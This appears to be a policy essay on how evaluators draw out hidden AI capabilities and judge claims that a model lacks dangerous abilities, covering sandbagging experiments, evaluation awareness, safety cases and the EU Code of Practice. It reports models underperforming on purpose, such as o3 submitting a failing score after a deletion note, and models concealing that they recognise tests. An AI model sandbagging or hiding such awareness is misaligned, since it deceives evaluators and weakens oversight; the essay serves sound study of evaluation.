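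A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. O'Brien's policy report *Evaluation Awareness* describes AISI's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but revealed this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The previous version identified them 72% of the time and revealed its awareness in 11% of interactions. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also found that leading models very rarely mentioned being tested, and cautions that they may often be aware of it without writing it down.

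A model can recognise a test without this changing the result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that a model's ability to recognise a test, its tendency to act on that recognition, and its control over doing so vary independently.

Most of the evidence for a change concerns conduct. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reports that altering a model's internal signs of awareness changed how readily it complied with harmful requests. In at least one case, an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the tests. Even for conduct, the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that models often behave more safely when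 they remark on being tested. It also reports that Knecht and colleagues found at most small effects on open reasoning models' answers when they inserted or deleted such remarks.

There is less evidence that awareness lowers capability scores. O'Brien describes a chemistry test that OpenAI and Apollo Research set for o3, with a hidden note saying that developers would delete models with high scores. The model worked out the right answers and then submitted a failing score. Tice's team cites a similar result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These cases show that a capable model with a reason to score badly can do so without being instructed to. But the test materials supplied that reason, as they did for Mistral Large, so the cases don't show that recognising a test is enough on its own to lower scores.

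Evaluators who know that the note matters can compare o3's scores with and without it. The problem is harder if a model infers the same incentive from the general look of a dangerous-capability test, because evaluators can't simply delete that cue.

### When elicitation gives an upper bound

Hubinger's *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023) sets out what evaluators must assume to conclude that a model can do no more than it did in their tests. If they only prompt the model, they must assume it isn't gaming the test. If they train it with reinforcement learning, they must assume it isn't exploration hacking. If they fine-tune it on examples drawn at random from the same pool as the test, they need only assume it isn't gradient hacking, which Hubinger expected to stay very difficult until models are well beyond human ability.

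Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* breaks the case for fine-tuning into steps:

1. If the model would underperform on the test, it also underperforms on the training tasks.
2. Training penalises that underperformance.
3. The penalty removes it.

If all three hold, the model's score after training should be close to the best it would do in use, or above it.

Random sampling makes the first step plausible only if there are enough tasks. Suppose an evaluator trains a model on five of ten dangerous tasks and tests it on the other five. If the model sandbags on just one of the test tasks, it will never underperform in training. This happened with Oak, where training on other tests did not reduce its sandbagging on hacking puzzles.

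Redwood Research argues that a sandbagging model may look suspicious if it underperforms on only a few tasks, because its results will be uneven, but that ordinary training is more likely to remove the behaviour if it underperforms on many. The results of the auditing games fit this argument fairly well. Oak's narrow sandbagging survived training on other tasks but aroused some suspicion beforehand. Cedar's broad sandbagging aroused none, but training on a single science example raised its score on hacking puzzles by 17 points.

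The second step fails if training rewards answers worse than the model could give. Llama-7B's demonstrations had this effect, because a model that copied them closely got no penalty for staying near Llama-7B's level. The same could happen with human teachers once models can do things that people can neither demonstrate nor judge. It could happen earlier, because AI agents often work differently from people. Redwood Research mentions a benchmark of research tasks on which agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts. An agent trained to copy the experts might do worse than one left to its own methods.

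The third step depends heavily on the training method. Reinforcement learning didn't restore the abilities of Jang's models, even though they received no reward for failing, because they produced too few successes to learn from. Hubinger suggests fine-tuning first on weak human examples and then using reinforcement learning to improve on them. As long as a model can't distinguish the tasks people can demonstrate from those they can't, it can't identify when holding back is safe. Redwood Research adds that people could tell the model which strategy to try next and check whether it does.

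Fine-tuning on good demonstrations succeeded at this step in nearly every experiment. Redwood Research is less confident about future models than Hubinger, and worries about more mundane failures than gradient hacking. A model that sandbags on one training task in 1,000 lowers its average score by at most 0.1 percentage points, so training gets only a weak signal to correct it. A model that learns a skill over a month of use may also have an ability that no short training run can reproduce.

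Researchers know that they have restored Cedar because they have its password and can compare the scores. They can't run the same check on an ability that nobody has ever seen the model use. The models in these studies are also much weaker than current ones, and people built nearly all of the concealment on purpose. Redwood Research thinks that success with several very different kinds of concealment would largely resolve the concern about deliberate concealment, because it would show that fine-tuning's success doesn't depend on how the underperformance arose.

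Even a successful argument of this kind covers only what the model itself would do in a fixed setting. To cover what people could do with the model, Redwood Research proposes separately comparing the testers with the likely attackers. A hundred full-time testers may well be more skilled than any lone terrorist who might use the model, but no team of testers can represent everyone who might modify published weights in later years.

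### Which abilities an input could have revealed

In most of these experiments, the right input would have shown the hidden ability without any change to the weights.

| Hidden ability | Input that shows it | Effect of changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Coding and maths in Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models | The password | One demonstration often restored most of it |
| Mistral Large's school maths, in Tice and colleagues | A note that penalises low scores instead of high ones | Two noisy versions recovered fully |
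| Cedar's and Oak's abilities, in Taylor and colleagues | Their passwords | One demonstration restored them |
| Coding with a trigger, in Jang and colleagues | The same task without the trigger | Demonstrations restored it, but rewards failed on the stubborn version |
| Biology with no trigger, in Jang and colleagues | None known | Rewards raised one version above 50% and did nothing for another |

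A full list of outputs would have exposed every ability in the first four rows. But the researchers chose those cases partly because an input could expose them, so the results support the view that complete prediction is enough less strongly than they appear to. The rules of the auditing games required each sandbagger to score at least 10 points better with its password, because otherwise nobody could have proved that it had the ability. Those rules excluded models like Model B, which no prompt can unlock, so the experiments can't show how common such models are.

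The biology models with no trigger most resemble Model B. They had the knowledge before the researchers trained them to fail, and the one that recovered did so only after its weights changed. Nobody tried every prompt, so some unusual wording might have worked as well. The pairs of small networks that Lee and colleagues trained to give the same outputs are better evidence that outputs can fail to show whether a model has a hidden ability, although the outputs matched only approximately.

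The results favour drawing abilities out when evaluators can't predict every output. The blue team missed Cedar after 160 hours of work with prompts, transcripts and probes, then found it with one worked example. The results give less support to the stronger claim that any ability fine-tuning brings out was already there, because Oak gained far more from one example than from its password, and honest models gained as well.

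Evidence from inside the models helped, but it was less reliable than a demonstration. Probes pointed to Cedar when its transcripts showed nothing suspicious, and adding noise restored Mistral Large's performance without anyone supplying a correct answer. All of these experiments used tasks with known answers, so they haven't tested internal evidence on tasks without known answers, where it would be most valuable.

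## What a claim of absence can cover

When a company says that its model lacks a dangerous capability, it is generalizing from a limited number of tests to an unlimited number of attempts. No such claim can cover everything someone might do with the model, because they could overwrite its weights with those of a more capable model. A claim of absence can therefore be true only within limits, and anyone who relies on it needs to know those limits.

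### Six conditions

Suppose a company tests an invented model, Model D, to see whether it can take over computer networks. The company could announce:

> Model D can't carry out cyberattacks.

This is a weak claim, because it doesn't say what would prove it wrong. If a customer used Model D with a better scaffold to take over a bakery's network, the company could reply that it had meant the model without tools. A well-formed claim leaves no room for that reply:

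> Given 48 hours and working alone through our service, Model D gains administrator control of fewer than 1% of the small-company networks described in our test plan. This holds even if five professional hackers with €100,000 have spent three months writing prompts and scaffolds for it and fine-tuning it on up to 1,000 examples. The claim expires on 30 June 2027, or earlier if we change the model, its tools or the fine-tuning limit.

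| Condition | In the claim about Model D | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| System boundary | The company's service, with any scaffold and up to 1,000 fine-tuning examples | The claim might cover only the bare model, which few people use |
| Inputs | Any prompt, for networks like those in the test plan | Someone might apply the claim to a power station |
| Success rule | Administrator control within 48 hours, with no human help during the attack | People might disagree about whether one stolen password counts |
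| Tolerated rate | Below 1% of networks | A reader might take the claim to mean "never" |
| Attackers' skill and budget | Five professionals, three months, €100,000 | An afternoon of prompting might pass for a serious test |
| Period | Until 30 June 2027, or until something relevant changes | Someone might rely on the claim after attack methods have improved |

To support the claim, the company could hire a team like the one it describes. The team would develop its best method on practice networks and then try it once on each of 300 new ones. If every attempt failed, the company could use the 3/n bound to conclude with 95% confidence that this method works on fewer than 1% of such networks. But another team of five might have found a better method. The company has to assume that its team did about as well as any similar team could, and it should state that assumption. Hiring several teams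 that work separately would make the assumption safer.

The expiry date also depends on how fast we assume training methods will improve. Suppose it would take 5,000 examples to teach Model D to attack networks, and better training methods halve that number every year. The company's limit of 1,000 examples would stop being enough after about 2.3 years, because 5,000/2^2.3 is roughly 1,000. Nobody knows the real rate of improvement, so setting an early expiry date and then retesting is safer than setting a late one.

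Someone who knew Model D's output function and had an accurate copy of the networks could calculate its success rate for any prompt and scaffold, without running 300 trials or stating a confidence level. They could not calculate the rate for the fine-tuned versions that the claim also covers.

### Lower bounds and undeclared assumptions

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations give only a lower bound on what a model can do. Failing a test doesn't prove that a model lacks the capability, because nobody has a reliable way to tell whether the testers got the model's best performance.

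Barnett and Thiergart's main example is CyberSecEval 2, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. A project called Naptime then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They also point out that models can learn from their prompts, so a model that narrowly fails at every part of a task might succeed after reading a manual.

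Complete prediction would have covered both cases, but not the further training that Barnett and Thiergart also mention.

They also question how long a claim of absence can last. Companies often test at intervals and treat new versions as safe between tests, because they expect a model to show a milder warning sign before it becomes dangerous. This assumes that such signs exist, that evaluators can detect them, and that there is enough time to act between the sign and the dangerous capability. If one improvement in training produced both at once, the company would get no warning.

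*Declare and Justify* argues that developers should state and defend the assumptions behind their evaluations. For Model D, the company would have to explain why its test networks are good substitutes for real ones, why its hired team is at least as skilled as the likely attackers, and why it thinks it has considered every important kind of attack.

People who rely on evaluations can accept that no test gives an upper bound for every possible method, but reply that nobody needs one. A safe can be rated by how long it resisted experts with certain tools, and the rating is useful even though every safe can be opened eventually. Similarly, an evaluator can try to show that a model is no help to a particular kind of attacker. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* takes the view that careful elicitation helps evaluators avoid underestimating models.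 In the experiments on hidden abilities, fine-tuning on good demonstrations nearly always worked.

Barnett and Thiergart accept this reply in principle for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators only have to find what attackers could find, and they may have advantages, such as access to versions without safety training. But Barnett and Thiergart think current evaluations very probably miss important threats or draw out too little of what models can do. The evaluators' advantages would also disappear if someone stole or published the weights, and a state might have more skill and money than any evaluator.

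The reply is much weaker for a model that acts on its own aims, since it might use its abilities more fully than any evaluator could get it to. Evaluators also can't fine-tune a model on examples of an attack that nobody has discovered. So evaluations can support a claim about amateurs using a well-secured model, but they offer much less support for a claim about a model whose weights are published or one more capable than its testers.

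### DeepMind's safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones so that readers can see what evidence each depends on and challenge any of them. In a safety case published in 2025, Google DeepMind claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers didn't intend.

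The argument has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of its own circumstances.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

The conclusion follows because a model that needs two abilities to succeed will fail if it lacks either one. DeepMind supported the first premise with published research and its own threat analysis, and the second with tests on substitute tasks.

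Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument using methods from industries such as aviation and car manufacturing. Their six reviewers each spent about one day a week on it for three months. They praised DeepMind for setting out its argument clearly, publishing its tests and listing some of the argument's weaknesses. But they judged the argument by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, and they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision. Some of their criticisms would be too harsh if it was exploratory research.

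The safety case lacked several of the conditions in the Model D example. It was unclear whether it covered only the language model or also its scaffolds, memory, tools and safeguards. It applied to "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. It didn't define severe harm, so the reviewers defined it as a single incident causing losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. It also didn't specify what would make the claim expire, although developers have commercial reasons to give models more situational awareness.

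The reviewers challenged the first premise, that severe harm requires exceptional stealth, with two accidents. In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012 a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. Neither case was sabotage, and Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. But a saboteur with the same access might have made the same kind of change without exceptional stealth, so the CrowdStrike case in particular is a good reason to doubt the premise.

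For the second premise, they asked whether the test results were more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. This can be written as a ratio:

L = P(model fails the tests | ability absent) / P(model fails the tests | ability present)

The reviewers gave no numbers because they thought any estimates would be too subjective, so the ones here are invented for illustration. Suppose a model without stealth fails the tests 98% of the time. If the testers use poor prompts, or the model sandbags, a model with stealth might fail 70% of the time. L is then 1.4, and failed tests should raise someone's confidence that the ability is absent from 50% to only 58%. If better elicitation reduced the 70% to 5%, L would be 19.6 and the same failed tests would raise that confidence from 50% to 95%.

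The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities as DeepMind's tasks measured them, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. They also objected that DeepMind hadn't proved the model wasn't sandbagging. Nobody can yet prove this for a large model, so it would be fairer to ask DeepMind to fine-tune the model on similar tasks and report whether its scores rose.

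The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone can't provide enough assurance for a decision with such high stakes. Much of the other evidence they wanted was about the company rather than the inside of the model. They think AI developers should show how they design, build and check their models, as well as how the finished models perform in tests, as aircraft makers have to do for their aircraft.

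DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and could comment on a draft, but the review's main text reports no reply to the criticisms. In the original safety case, DeepMind acknowledged some possible flaws but maintained that the argument would hold in the near future. The reviewers objected that the safety case didn't estimate the remaining risks or explain why they were acceptable.

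Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also argues through numbered claims, one of which is that its models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". This is more cautious than saying they have none, and the report lists ways the claim could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said that the company could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also reaches this level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

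The statement left open whether the model had the capability. OpenAI had internal test results from the previous few days and expert opinions, and decided that these weren't enough to defend a claim of absence. It paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules and began monitoring the model's actions in all agentic uses. The announcement gave no scores, so outsiders couldn't judge how close the decision was.

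By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. The model had scored 100% on a test of building attacks from known flaws, but some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During this test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

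Astra couldn't have memorised attacks on unknown flaws, so this is strong evidence that it has a dangerous capability. Whether this evidence shows that Astra can attack "many" critical systems is a matter of judgement, because the expert tests that OpenAI describes covered one browser and one operating system. AISI's December network test later added evidence from a different kind of target.

### Anthropic's verdict on Opus 5.5

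Anthropic made a claim of absence about chemical and biological weapons, for which it uses two capability thresholds. Anthropic says that a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and that a model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, concludes that the model has CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2 capabilities.

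Its main reason is a comparison with an earlier model, Mythos 5.1. Across Anthropic's tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1, and it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept the earlier model below CB-2. Those remaining weaknesses are a better reason than the similarity, because small differences between models can add up. If each new model were only 10% more capable than the last, the ninth would be more than twice as capable as the first.

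The earlier verdicts were also uncertain. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". In June, it called its verdict on Mythos 5 much less clear than those on previous models, and thought that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore be below CB-2 and still give dangerous people substantial help.

The wording of the threshold has changed too. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, reports that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. It now requires a model to be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but a model that doubled an expert team's speed without replacing anyone might meet only the old wording.

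MCNAIR reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1 and found that Anthropic's verdict depended on tests that require a lot of human work. The newest automated test for CB-2 that it identified dated from May 2026.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic cites predictions of the model's outputs as evidence for its verdict. Anthropic comes closest, because it infers what Opus 5.5 can't do from the model's resemblance to an earlier one. Anthropic could test this reasoning by recording how well it expects expert teams to do with a new model before they try it.

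In November, Anthropic judged that a newer model, Mythos 5.2, was also below CB-2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which experts used the model on difficult scientific tasks. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were.

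Mowshowitz agrees with the verdict but asks what score would have changed it. The verdict stayed the same even though the estimate of time saved nearly doubled between the two models, so readers can't tell how much higher the estimate would have to be to change the verdict. Stating the success rule and the tolerated rate before the exercise would answer his question.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being tested more often than recent Claude models before it. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. If the model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a claim of absence based on those tests may not cover the same tasks when they look real to the model.

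### What the EU Code requires

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that signing is voluntary, but regulators will presume that companies following the Code comply with the Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, enforcement began on 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

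Under Appendix 3.2 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), companies that sign must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. The methods must minimise the risk that testers draw out too little of what a model can do, and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. The Code's definition of deception includes a model detecting a test and underperforming. Its examples of suitable methods include fine-tuning, prompting, and changes to tools, scaffolds or the amount of computing a model uses while it answers.

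The Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation skills of the people likely to misuse the model, and to give it the tools it is likely to have in real use. Barnett and Thiergart consider this comparison with attackers necessary. The Code also requires companies to give testers adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal activity and the version with the fewest safeguards. It suggests that at least 20 working days is enough for most evaluations.

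These rules neither require proof that a model isn't sandbagging nor set a score that would show it. Fine-tuning on good demonstrations worked well in experiments, so it would be a natural way to comply, but the Code lists fine-tuning only as an example.

The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, reproduced online by the Future of Life Institute, also requires companies to add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for tests that failed to draw out all of a model's capabilities and for capabilities that improve after the assessment. Companies must tell the EU's AI Office why they consider the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that justification. DeepMind's reviewers had found that its safety case listed no such conditions.

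The Code lets companies define their own levels of risk, as long as these are measurable and based on capabilities, so two companies could both comply while using very different standards for the absence of a capability. Companies could borrow a precise description of attackers from the Code's rules on protecting models from theft: about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million.

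It is harder to tell how thoroughly companies elicit their models' abilities in practice. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with Appendix 3.2. It records practices such as setting flexible limits on output length in hacking tests and reporting whether a model succeeds at least once in five attempts in weapons tests. Both give a model more chances to succeed, but neither would reveal an ability that appears only after fine-tuning.

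The Code's examples of evaluation methods include quizzes, practical tasks, simulations and studies of uplift. Predicting a model's outputs isn't among them, but the list isn't exhaustive, so a company could submit successful predictions alongside its test results.
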